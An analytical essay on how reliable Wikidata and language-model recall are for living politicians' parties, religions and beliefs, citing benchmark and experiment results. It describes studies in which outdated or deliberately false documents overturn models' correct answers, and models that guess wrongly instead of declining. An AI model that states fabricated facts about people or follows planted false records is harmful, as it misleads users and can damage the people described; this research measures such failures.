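Legislators are probably the living people whom Wikidata covers best. Haider, Cypionka and Teich (2026), in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata*, looked for an item on each of the 4,325 people who spoke in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, between 1949 and 2021, including ministers and guests who were never members. They searched by name and party, then by name alone, settled doubtful cases by hand, and counted how many speakers had each property. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, counted some of the same properties for 6.5 million people, using data downloaded on August 6, 2026. A dash marks properties that Kronk did not measure.

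| Property | Bundestag speakers | 6.5 million people in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 99.98% | 80.3% |
| Citizenship | 99.6% | 38.3% |
| Place of birth | 99.5% | 36.1% |
| Political party | 98.4% | – |
| Position held | 97.9% | – |
| Education | 24.0% | – |
| Religion or worldview | 13.0% | – |
| Political ideology | under 1% | – |

The citizenship row gives an idea of how atypical the Bundestag is. Nearly every speaker has a citizenship on record, compared with fewer than four in ten of Kronk's 6.5 million people. Coverage is also uneven by region. Western Europe and North America account for about 53 percent of the citizenship statements but only 14 percent of the world's population. Coverage of a provincial legislator in Pakistan could be far thinner than coverage of these German speakers.

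Haider and colleagues conclude that volunteers have concentrated on identities and offices and neglected fuller biographies. Beliefs are recorded even less often than education. Party membership is close to complete, but only 564 of the 4,325 speakers have a religion recorded. Political ideology isn't among the properties that at least 1 percent of speakers have, so at most 43 speakers can have one recorded, even though the speakers were professional politicians and transcripts of their speeches survive.

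Wikidata records some political information outside the ideology field, so a model that checks only that field will miss it. Under the general property "member of", Wikidata lists 73 speakers in the Parlamentarische Linke and 48 in Netzwerk Berlin, two factions among the Social Democrats in the Bundestag. Faction membership is more informative about where a Social Democrat stands within her party than a label such as "social democracy".

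The ideology values that Wikidata does record may also need to be treated with caution. Programming Historian, a site of tutorials for historians, describes Wikidata's data on heads of state as fairly complete, but warns of "strange findings" about the ideology of Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president who died in 1970, and of other heads of state. If the ideology field gives odd results for such closely studied politicians, a backbencher's entry deserves no more trust.

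At least 51 percent of the Bundestag speakers are dead, so coverage among living speakers may differ from these figures. If everyone without a recorded date of death is alive, there are 2,121 living speakers. Only 69 speakers lack a recorded party, so even if all 69 are alive, 96.7 percent of living speakers have one. Coverage of religion among the living is much less certain. The 564 speakers with a recorded religion could all be dead or all be alive, so coverage could be anywhere from 0 to 27 percent, and the study's data can't narrow that range.

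The religion values are also inconsistent. Wikidata links 208 speakers to the Catholic Church, an institution, and 64 to Catholicism, a creed. Another 102 have "Lutheran Churches", 69 have "Lutheranism" and 82 have "Protestant church". A program that searched only for "Catholic Church" would miss nearly a quarter of the Catholics, assuming nobody has both values. Different editors probably picked different items for the same thing, rather than carefully distinguishing membership of a church from belief in its creed. A model should therefore not read "Catholicism" as evidence of stronger belief than "Catholic Church".

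Some people are also more likely than others to have a record. Among the 15,240 people in Kronk's data with a stated sexual orientation, 75.5 percent were not heterosexual, against about 12 percent in the surveys Kronk used for comparison. Editors apparently record an orientation when it is unusual and leave the field empty otherwise. Kronk didn't study religion, but editors seem likely to treat it similarly, noting the faith of a bishop or a famous convert more often than that of a legislator who is a lapsed Lutheran. If so, the recorded religions are a poor guide to the religions of people without a record. A developer who used them to estimate how common Methodism is among legislators, and then guessed Oldane's religion from that estimate, would be relying on a skewed sample.

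Rules for deferring to Wikidata should therefore treat party and religion differently. A model that looks up a Bundestag politician's party will almost always find an entry, so the question is how much weight to give it. If it looks up religion, it will find nothing about seven times in eight, so what it does when the field is empty matters more than how it handles conflicts.

### What coverage and references leave open

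None of these percentages measures accuracy, since a speaker with the wrong party still counts as covered. Haider and colleagues' first search compared the party in the parliamentary record with the party in Wikidata. The number of speakers who matched at that step would have been a rough check on the party field, at least for people who never switched parties, but they report only the final links.

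The Bundestag's own directory, which gives each elected member's party during their term of office, would allow a better check. A researcher could compare it with Wikidata's dated statements and count the disagreements, though a person would have to examine each one because the directory can contain errors too. No comparable source exists for religion, so the closest substitute is to check whether the reference cited for a statement supports it.

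Checking whether a reference supports a claim is a stricter test than checking whether one exists. The link may be dead. The page may be a biography that never mentions religion, because an editor added it to support a date of birth and someone later reused it. Or the reference may name only the Wikipedia edition from which a volunteer copied the value, so the original source, if there is one, is in a footnote elsewhere.

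Copying of this kind can also make an unsupported claim look sourced. Wikipedia's policy warns editors about circular reporting, in which a journalist takes a claim from a Wikipedia article and an editor later cites the journalist in support of it. The same can happen through Wikidata. Suppose a volunteer guessed from Oldane's school that she was a Methodist and added this to her Wikidata item. A local paper could repeat the claim, and another volunteer could then cite the paper as a source for it. The claim would now have a reference to a real newspaper and would pass any filter that only checks whether a reference exists.

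A model with web access can catch some of these cases by reading the cited page. It should check whether the page names the right person, whether it contains the claim, and whether the claim comes from that person's own words or from the reporter. It should also compare the page's date with the date the statement was added to Wikidata, because a page newer than the statement can't be its original source.

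### How a membership goes stale

Because the party property covers past members, old affiliations accumulate. The thirteen parties that each account for at least 1 percent of the Bundestag speakers have 4,981 memberships in total, but only 4,256 speakers have any party listed. That is at least 725 more memberships than people who hold them, so a program that treats every membership as current would put hundreds of politicians in two parties at once.

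Of those memberships, 369 are in the Nazi Party. Another 234 are in the Socialist Unity Party, the East German Christian Democrats and the Party of Democratic Socialism, none of which still exists under that name. For these parties, a model can infer the latest date a membership could have ended, even if an editor left out the end date. For example, nobody can have belonged to the Nazi Party after the Allies abolished it in 1945. A model can't infer this for the Civic Union, which is still active.

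To record a resignation from a party properly, an editor has to add an end date to the old membership and, if the person has joined another party, add the new one. If the editor adds the new party but forgets the end date, the item shows two undated memberships. Marking the new one as preferred would help, but that is a third step. Editors add start and end dates to politicians' records inconsistently, and Wikidata doesn't schedule reviews, so an outdated record stays as it is until somebody notices.

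How many records are stale at any moment depends on how often people change and how long editors take to catch up. If a fraction λ of people change party each year and the average delay before the edit is d years, then for small values

$$\text{share of stale records} \approx \lambda d$$

Suppose 3 percent of records go out of date each year, a rate invented for illustration. If editors take a month to correct each one, 0.25 percent of records are stale at any given time. If they take two years, 6 percent are stale, which is more than half of the 10 percent error that a 90 percent threshold allows. The decay formula in the previous section gave worse results because it followed a single record that nobody corrects, whereas this calculation covers a whole database in which editors eventually correct every error.

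Wikidata's delay in recording a change of party can be measured, at least for legislators. Parliaments and newspapers publish the dates on which members switch, and Wikidata keeps the time of every edit, so the delay is the difference between the two. A developer should calculate it separately for prominent and obscure politicians, because an average dominated by party leaders would understate the delay for backbenchers. This method rarely works for religion, since few people announce when they stopped believing.

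Some organizations have their own reasons to track changes in office. OpenSanctions compiles profiles of politically exposed persons, the officials whom banks screen for corruption risks. It monitors Wikidata's items for political positions and tracks who holds each post over time. About 69 percent of the Bundestag speakers have an OpenSanctions identifier on their Wikidata items. No similar service seems likely to appear for religious affiliation, because a bank has much less reason to care whether a junior minister has left her church.

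PoliLoom, a tool for updating politicians' Wikidata records, has people check proposed changes before they enter the database. The tool shortens d in the formula. The human check should stop a program from recording a party change for the wrong Mira Oldane, which matters more for living people than speed does. But updates can go only as fast as volunteers can check them, and checking does not help if nobody has proposed adding a resignation.

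### Vandalism and the copies it leaves behind

Deliberate falsehoods tend to have a much shorter delay than neglected resignations do. On a Saturday at about 11 in the morning, a user called "The Arab Man" changed data about Reuven Rivlin, then Israel's president, to describe him as "president of the Zionist occupation state". Apple's Siri repeated the description to people who asked about him. Editors removed it that afternoon, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet that relied partly on the Israeli news sites i24 and Ynet. The false entry therefore lasted a matter of hours. (The article blurs the line between Wikipedia and Wikidata, so it is not certain which of the two the vandal edited.)

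The insult concerned Rivlin's office rather than his beliefs, but a vandal could have changed his religion in the same way. People probably wouldn't have reacted as fast to that change. They noticed the phrase about a Zionist occupation state because it was outrageous. If someone changes a legislator's religion from Lutheranism to Catholicism, the new value looks plausible, and only a reader who already knows the legislator's religion would notice the error.

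Products that copy the data can keep an error after editors remove it. Siri was still reporting Stan Lee's death the next morning, according to *Siri Was Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday* (2018). Poynter (2018) found that on May 31, 2018, an editor removed "Nazism" from the California Republican Party's Wikipedia article within a minute of its appearance, but Google seems to have copied the page before that. An earlier insertion of the word, which lasted longer, would also explain what Google displayed.

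Copying the database less often makes errors rarer but longer-lasting, so it doesn't reduce users' average exposure to them. Suppose that a false value stays up for six hours and an assistant refreshes its copy once a day at a random time. The assistant has a one in four chance of copying the false value, and if it does, users see it for a full day. The average exposure is therefore six hours, the same as if the assistant read the live database. With weekly copies, the chance falls to one in 28, but users would see the false value for a week, so the average is still six hours.

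For claims about living people, the rare, long-lasting errors are probably worse, since more users see each one and it can harm the person for longer. A delay can help only if someone uses it to check new edits before they enter the copy. Wikidata's vector database is also a copy that is updated infrequently, so if its snapshot listed the wrong religion for someone, the error would stay in the search text until the next build, even after an editor had corrected the live item.

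## Tests of what models recall about people

Measuring how accurately a model recalls facts about people requires asking it questions and comparing its answers with an outside source. Researchers have mostly done this with dates, places and jobs, which are easy to check. Few have tested recall of religious beliefs or opinions, and the closest tests use dead philosophers, quotations and political parties instead of living individuals.

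### Biographies checked fact by fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, tested three early assistants on biographies. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from many countries and professions and at every level of fame, and asked each assistant for a bio of each person. About 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so grading whole sentences would have been too crude. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, therefore split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that make one claim each, and paid annotators corrected the list. Other annotators looked for each fact in English Wikipedia. If A is the list of facts in a biography y, its score is

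$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\text{Wikipedia supports } a]$$

and a model's overall score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write.

InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent and ChatGPT 58.3 percent. Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5 percent. ChatGPT declined 14 percent of the requests and InstructGPT almost none, so part of ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT may come from skipping the people it had the least information about.

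A person's fame affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80 percent for the people who appear most often in training text to 16 percent for those who appear least often. Accuracy also fell toward the end of each biography. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with facts that are often repeated in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Biographies seldom open with a person's religion or opinions, so these would usually come in the less accurate part.

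Those assistants are long obsolete, and their scores are little guide to current models. The choice of facts still matters because most later tests use the same kind. The researchers chose biographies for being "objective (not subjective or debatable)", and they scored statements on the assumption that nobody can dispute whether Wikipedia supports them. That assumption holds for a birth date, but not for "Oldane is a socialist" if her article quotes both a columnist who calls her one and her own denial.

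Even so, five of the 30 unsupported statements from Perplexity that the researchers examined were subjective. One was a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Perplexity copied accurately from Wikipedia but presented as fact, without attribution. A columnist's label for Oldane could be presented as her ideology in the same way. The sample mixes living people, such as the fighter Glover Teixeira, with dead ones, such as Boseman, and the scores don't separate them.

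### How often models guess

PersonQA, a test that OpenAI uses, consists of short questions about people, with wrong answers counted separately from refusals. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives results for three models without web access. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
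| o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 23% |

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, even o4-mini averages about −2.9 points per question, while a model that never answered would score zero. These were small models, and OpenAI says larger ones recall more and hallucinate less.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test on many subjects besides people that measures knowledge and guessing separately. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but GPT-5 answered 81 percent of the rest wrongly and Grok 4 answered 64 percent wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16 percent right and answered 26 percent of the rest wrongly.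 GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49 percent of all the questions, and Haiku to about 22 percent. Haiku would have been the better choice for questions about people's beliefs, where wrong answers do more harm than declining to answer, even though it got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5.

Models now answer far more of the test's questions correctly than in 2025, though the comparison may not be exact because Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, has revised it. The firm's results page, *All evaluations*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 percent accuracy. Guessing rates vary widely. The page lists two Gemini 4 models at 4 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, had a rate of 59 percent in the firm's November 2026 tests.

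How much guessing is tolerable depends on how much the model knows. With accuracy A, guessing rate g and the penalty of 9, the average score per question is

$$A - 9(1-A)g$$

At 39 percent accuracy, this is positive only if the model guesses on fewer than 7 percent of the questions it can't answer. At 79 percent accuracy, the limit rises to 42 percent. But a model that is right 79 percent of the time overall may be right far less often about minor legislators, so the stricter limit applies to questions about them.

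A model's behavior can also change when the question is about a person. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested three models on ten domains of 100 subjects each. The models were asked to list every fact they knew about a subject, or to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. Their answers were compared with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. All three models did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other domain. The sources supported 82 percent of what it stated about people, but it recovered only 13.5 percent of the facts in those sources. Giordano and Razniewski suspect deliberate abstention, perhaps caused by safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge. If so, the model's developer has already trained it to follow a rough policy of saying less about people.

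Models don't reliably show that restraint. The same researchers made up 100 subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts", and the right answer for each was an empty list. GPT-5.4 gave facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. The examples are places, prizes and institutions rather than people, so the rates may differ for an invented legislator like Oldane.

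Results also depend on reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 subjects blank at low effort and only 15 at high effort, but the share of its statements that the sources supported fell from 85 to 77 percent. Anyone measuring a model's accuracy to set a deference policy should therefore use the effort level that users will get.

### Influences on philosophers

Wikidata has a field for who influenced a person, which is closer to belief than birthplace is. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, fill in this field and five others for philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The comparison covers 1,527 philosophers, none still living. A generated value counted as a match if it contained the Wikidata value, was contained in it, or shared at least 60 percent of its words. Boudourides then looked up the values that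 didn't match in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

| Field | Values generated | In neither database |
|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 1,204 | 40.4% |
| Date of death | 1,076 | 73.1% |
| Place of birth | 1,134 | 80.3% |
| Influenced by | 424 | 89.6% |

The figure for dates of death is strong evidence of bad recall, since each person has only one. The figure for influences is much harder to interpret. For Kuno Fischer, a German historian of philosophy, the model gave a birth date in April 1824 where Wikidata has July, an ordinary error. It also listed Hegel and Kant as his influences. Wikidata's influences field was empty, so both names counted as mismatches, although Fischer wrote volumes about each. For Carl Stumpf, Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano and the model answered Franz Brentano. Stumpf studied under Brentano, so the model was probably right and the record incomplete.

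The published precision and recall imply that Wikidata holds only about 330 influences for all 1,527 philosophers, so more than three quarters of the philosophers have none listed. DBpedia confirmed only about five of the 385 influences that didn't match Wikidata. The 89.6 percent therefore measures how often two sparse databases fail to confirm an answer, and the share of false answers could be much lower.

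This doesn't show that the model knew anything about Fischer, either. "Hegel and Kant" is a safe guess for almost any German philosopher of his century, so a model could be right about most of them without having read about any. A test of belief claims should therefore count answers that a source contradicts separately from answers that no source mentions. It should also include people whose views are unusual for their background, because those views are hard to guess.

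### Religion in a database extracted from a model

GPTKB, a knowledge base built from GPT-4.1's answers, shows how often the model gave a person's religion without being asked specifically about it. Its creators asked the model for facts about a starting subject, then about each new name in the answers, and repeated this until they had over 100 million statements. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found about 1.2 million people in GPTKB, living and dead, and a religion for 81,675 of them, just under 7 percent.

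Most of those are people known partly for their religion, such as bishops, rabbis and monks. The last section suggested that Wikidata's editors choose whose religion to record in much the same way. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to mention religion fairly sparingly when nobody has asked about it specifically. But GPTKB can't show how the model would respond to a user who asks for Oldane's religion.

The researchers had another model check samples of the statements against web search results, and it rated 75 percent true. Politics had the highest share of false statements, 27.3 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for statements about persons. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the tested model mirrors polarized political debate. The figure is weak evidence for that, because the sample may be very small. Eight true statements and three false ones would give exactly the reported percentages for politics.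 The paper gives no separate accuracy figure for religion.

### Who said it

To answer with a person's own words, a model must know which words are theirs. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by asking them who wrote each of nearly 8,000 quotations by 2,968 authors. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right about 25 to 27 percent of the time, and 21 to 23 percent of the time on a second set with 3,324 authors. At least six of the other models scored below 10 percent on both sets.

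Getting a quarter right is far better than chance with thousands of possible authors, but it is much too low for a model to attribute a remark from memory. The researchers switched reasoning off in nearly all the models, and scores might be higher with it on. Accuracy rose with an author's fame, which the researchers estimated from the number of Google results for the name. Even among authors matched for fame, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified white men about ten percentage points more often than white women, Black men or Black women.

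Models also left out names they could have given. When the prompt asked only for the context of a quotation, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 27 to 13 percent. It named no author for 47 percent of quotations by white men and 64 percent of those by Black women. Adding the author's name to the prompt reduced its failures to around 4 percent. A model given the source may still omit the speaker, but most of the problem is recall.

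The authors include living people, such as the novelist Alice Walker, but the scores don't separate living authors from dead ones. The test also starts with the words and asks for the person, whereas a user who asks about Oldane starts with the person. A model that succeeds in one direction may fail in the other. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that GPT-4.1 had listed for one spouse and asked it about the other. It gave the right name for 9 percent, nothing for 13 percent and a wrong answer for the rest.

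### Rare names and shared names

The simplest reason for bad recall is that the training text contained too little about the person. Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) presents a test for what a model has stored about an individual, intended to help with deletion requests under European privacy law. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false endings of a sentence about the person, across several wordings. If the true ending ranks first, the model has probably stored the association. Across 200 people and 15 models, recall was better for people with a larger presence on the web, and in larger models.

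GPTKB appears to contradict this. As its creators' questions moved further from the starting subject, fewer of the names had a Wikidata entry, but the accuracy of the statements stayed about the same. The likely explanation is that the model supplied GPTKB's names itself and was free to produce very little about each, whereas Min and colleagues picked the people and asked for a whole biography, as a user does when asking about a local councillor.

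Shared names cause a different error, in which the model recalls a true fact about somebody else. In GPTKB, for example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* is married to the real Hamilton's wife instead of the character based on her. Over 4,000 of its family relationships link fictional characters to real people in this way, usually because a name was matched to its better-known bearer. If a famous preacher were also called Mira Oldane, a model could attribute the preacher's religion to the legislator with high confidence, because it had read so much about the preacher.

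More capable software can't always fix this. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had an AI agent audit a set of name matches. The agent mostly declined to judge obscure names and names shared by several people or places, and rightly so, because the name and type of entity weren't enough to tell them apart. In a conversation, the model can also ask the user for the person's country or office.

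A model can also guess facts about a person from their name. The same work compares language models with a standard statistical method that estimates people's race from their surname and where they live. The models outperformed this method by a large margin on surnames missing from the census list it uses, which suggests that they generalize from the form of the name. A model could similarly infer a plausible religion for someone it has never read about.

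### Party stereotypes

Party is the obvious basis for guessing a politician's beliefs, but models exaggerate what parties stand for. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from a long-running American election survey. In one, respondents place themselves on a scale from 1, for government health insurance, to 7, for private insurance. The researchers averaged the answers within each party, Democratic and Republican, then asked six models where each party stands. They also had human respondents' guesses of where each party stands.

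Suppose that Republicans average R and Democrats average D on a question where Republicans score higher. The study models the guess about Republicans as

$$\hat{R} = R + \gamma(R - D)$$

so γ is zero for an accurate guess and grows as the guess exaggerates the gap. Averaged over the questions, γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, people would put Republicans at about 4.9, GPT-4 at 5.4 and the other two at 6.2. The values varied a lot from question to question.

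A party's platform may be more extreme than its average supporter, in which case some of the apparent exaggeration is accurate. But the human respondents faced the same ambiguity, and all six models exaggerated more than they did on average.

Jeoung and colleagues explain the pattern with the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to exaggerate whatever sets a group apart. Only about 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, but fewer than 2 percent of people worldwide do, so red hair seems typical of the Irish. Opposition to nuclear power similarly sets the Civic Union apart. A model that infers Oldane's view from her former party could wrongly assume that she shares the party's position and also overstate that position.

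This is an extrapolation, since the study tested two American parties and no individual politicians. The models are also old, and *Polistemics* (2026) notes that recall of party positions varies by model and by party. Warning the models about the heuristic helped some of them. The warning cut one measure of GPT-4's stereotyping on the survey questions by about three quarters, but raised the same measure for a small Llama model.

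### Answers that have gone out of date

What models recall can also be out of date, as records can. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned something in a given year. They took the correct answers from Wikidata records that include dates. Most of the questions concern living people, but they cover jobs and ownership, not beliefs.

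Llama 2, with a training cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, but Josh Shapiro held the office by 2024. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, so the cutoff alone can't explain that mistake. The training text probably contained more about Tuchel's time at the club than about his successors'. A model trained after Oldane's resignation could still name the Civic Union for the same reason.

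The models' uncertainty did not reveal such changes. The researchers tested whether existing methods, based on signs of uncertainty, inconsistency or error, could identify facts that had changed since the cutoff. The probability that a changed fact scored higher than an unchanged one was between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold of 90 percent confidence therefore does little to prevent stale answers, and a developer has to account for the time since the cutoff separately, as with the age of a record.

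The researchers' own method, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it answers, did much better, at 0.80 to 0.93. In a simulation where only 20 percent of the facts could be looked up, the classifier found 63 percent of the stale ones, compared with 49 percent when facts were chosen by how often their type tends to change. The activations can't contain news from after training, so the classifier presumably detects signs that a change was coming. Training text contains many such signs for offices, such as term limits, polls and calls for a coach to go. A legislator who is losing her faith may leave none, so the method is more likely to help with Oldane's party than with her religion.

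## Experiments in which the retrieved evidence is wrong, missing or out of date

When a model looks a person up, the retrieved text can contradict what the model remembers from training. To find out which one the model follows, researchers supply the text in the prompt themselves, alter it, and compare the answers. None of the experiments below covers a living person's religion or opinions. The closest use party positions and party memberships, and the rest use medical advice, software settings and invented people.

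### Earlier conflict experiments

Early results conflicted. Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a different name. Models kept their remembered answer 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent text written to support a different answer, and the models followed the text 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The quantity of evidence also matters. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages instead of one, models relied on memory less than 3.6 percent of the time.

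Plausible conflicting text also misleads newer models, cutting GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89 percent to 34 percent on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge. A Wikidata record is short and well formed, and nothing around it contradicts it, so its effect on a model is probably closer to that of Xie's fluent text than to that of a passage with one name swapped.

Belief claims could be an exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports tests with facts that change over time or that people dispute, and most belief claims fit that description. The more changeable a fact was, the less the retrieved text influenced the model's answer. Changeability predicted this resistance better than the fact's popularity did. A model might therefore still give Oldane's old party as her current one, even with her resignation statement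 in the prompt. However, a later test with medical advice found almost no such resistance.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Some heads promote the retrieved text and others promote the model's memory, but they can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly. Adjusting one head may therefore not reliably make the model defer to either source.

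### Party positions with altered evidence

The records in *Polistemics* are the closest to a person's stated opinions. They come from two official voting guides for the 2025 national elections, the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer. Each record gives a party's stance (agree, neutral or disagree) on a policy statement, such as that Germany should continue its military support for Ukraine, and the party's own explanation. Oldane's Wikidata item contains no such stances or explanations.

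A model rewrote each explanation as a passage of four to six sentences that opens with the stance. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash then described the positions of 15 parties under six conditions. They were told to use the evidence and to say so if it didn't contain the answer, but they weren't forbidden to use their own knowledge. The scores below are averages for the three models on the German data.

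| Condition | What the model received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The party's own passage | 97% |
| Noisy | The passage, placed among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | Instead of the passage, one from the most distant party with the opposite stance | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | The passage, rewritten to hide the stance | 85% |
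| Contradictory | The passage, plus one from the most similar party with the opposite stance | 80% |

Each percentage combines up to three scores. Faithfulness measures whether the answer reproduces the stance and reasons in the evidence without inventing or merging anything. Impartiality measures whether it avoids praise, criticism, loaded language and softening, and attributes the party's views to the party. Epistemic calibration measures whether it is as certain as the evidence allows, states the evidence's limits and uses no outside knowledge. Three smaller models judged each answer by majority vote on yes-or-no questions, and no person checked their verdicts.

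To pass the counterfactual test, a model had to report the position given in the passage, which was the opposite of the party's real one. The high score therefore means that all three models deferred to the passage almost completely, even about major parties whose real positions they probably knew. If the false passage had been a vandalized Wikidata record, the same behavior would have spread the error.

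When given no evidence, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time. Claude and Qwen nearly always noted that the evidence was missing but sometimes answered from recall anyway, and they scored 83 and 74 percent. Three checks applied in this condition, and an answer from recall would usually fail two of them, which suggests that about a quarter of Claude's answers and two fifths of Qwen's relied on recall. Of these recalled answers, 93 percent of Claude's and 79 percent of Qwen's matched the party's real stance.

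The benchmark penalizes all such answers, but the decision rule would not penalize all of them. With a penalty of 9 for an error, Claude's recalled answers average 0.3 points each and were worth giving, while Qwen's average −1.1 and were not. Claude's 93 percent accuracy on parties is a poor guide to its accuracy on individuals, because a view like Oldane's on nuclear power is much harder to guess. A party can take only three stances on each statement, its general outlook makes many of them easy to guess, and both models' training ended close to the elections.

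When a database lacks the relevant fact, having many other facts doesn't make up for it. *MissDiag* (2026) removed different kinds of facts from knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) and had a range of systems answer questions from what was left. Removing the facts next to the answer hurt the answers most consistently, while removing some other context made no difference or helped.

Models flagged vague evidence less often than missing evidence. The vague passages imitated how politicians avoid questions, such as by calling an issue a top priority without saying what they would do, or by making their support depend on a condition that nobody can measure. Models flagged the evidence as unclear in only 61 percent of answers, and in about a quarter they added claims that it didn't contain. This result probably applies well to individuals. If Oldane tells an interviewer that any new reactor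 must earn the public's trust, a model could easily report that as support or opposition.

When the evidence was contradictory, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often reported only the first passage, and Claude mentioned both without fully describing either. Models and conditions ranked the same in the Dutch data, but the models did not favor the first passage there. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, models typically merged the opposing positions into one. *Polistemics* suggests that a model that knows little about a party may not recognize the conflict. Models usually know even less about a minor legislator, so they might blend her old and new views too. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

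### Softened language and hidden party names

The models in *Polistemics* also toned down what parties said, GPT-5.4 most of all. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", GPT-5.4 kept more of the original intensity in the German data, so the party names had affected how it reported the same words. The increase was largest for the far-right AfD and smallest for the Social Democrats.

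The evidence for softening is weaker than the other results. The judges agreed least about it, and the German pattern appeared in the Dutch data only when models answered in English, where it was half as strong. The rewriting step had also roughly doubled the density of words such as "massive" and "unacceptable", so some of the softening may have restored the original tone. However, models didn't soften the passages that the rewriting had expanded most more often. When describing an individual, quoting them directly avoids the problem.

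When the evidence was vague, hiding names also made answers about most parties slightly more faithful and better calibrated, perhaps because the models could no longer fill gaps with prior knowledge of the party. Software could do the same for Oldane by replacing her name with a placeholder while the model processes the evidence, then restoring it afterward. The gain would probably be small, and two of the models did worse on the BSW when its name was hidden.

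### Correct answers overturned by old documents

A politician's record is probably more likely to be outdated than forged. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose correct answer has reversed: 100 on law, 87 on medicine, 70 on online platform policies and 60 on software. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, but guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. Each question comes with an outdated document and a current one in the same format, both based on official sources.

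Their first measure is the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturns:

$$P = \frac{\text{answers right without a document but wrong with the outdated one}}{\text{answers right without a document}}$$

Questions that the model gets wrong on its own don't count, so P isolates the damage done by the document.

On medical questions, adding an outdated document overturned 37 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and 30 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 75 and 66 percent. The samples are small, at 51 and 53 questions, but for each model the instruction made 19 right answers wrong and corrected none.

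Larger models did no better. With the instruction, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost 85 percent of its correct medical answers and the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 91 percent. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions in every field correctly, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost fewer in the other fields, including 12 of 46 in law, but those samples are too small to give reliable rates.

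Models followed good evidence just as readily. When given the current medical document and the same instruction, they corrected 97 to 100 percent of their errors and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. The models therefore followed documents whether or not the documents were still valid.

Whether this makes deference harmful depends on how often each source is right. In the earlier invented figures, the record is right 90 percent of the time and the model's recall 70 percent, so the record could correct recall on 27 percent of questions and mislead it on 7 percent. If the model accepts 97 percent of the corrections and gives up 75 percent of the right answers that the record contradicts, it gains about 26 points and loses about 5, raising its accuracy from 70 to 91 percent.

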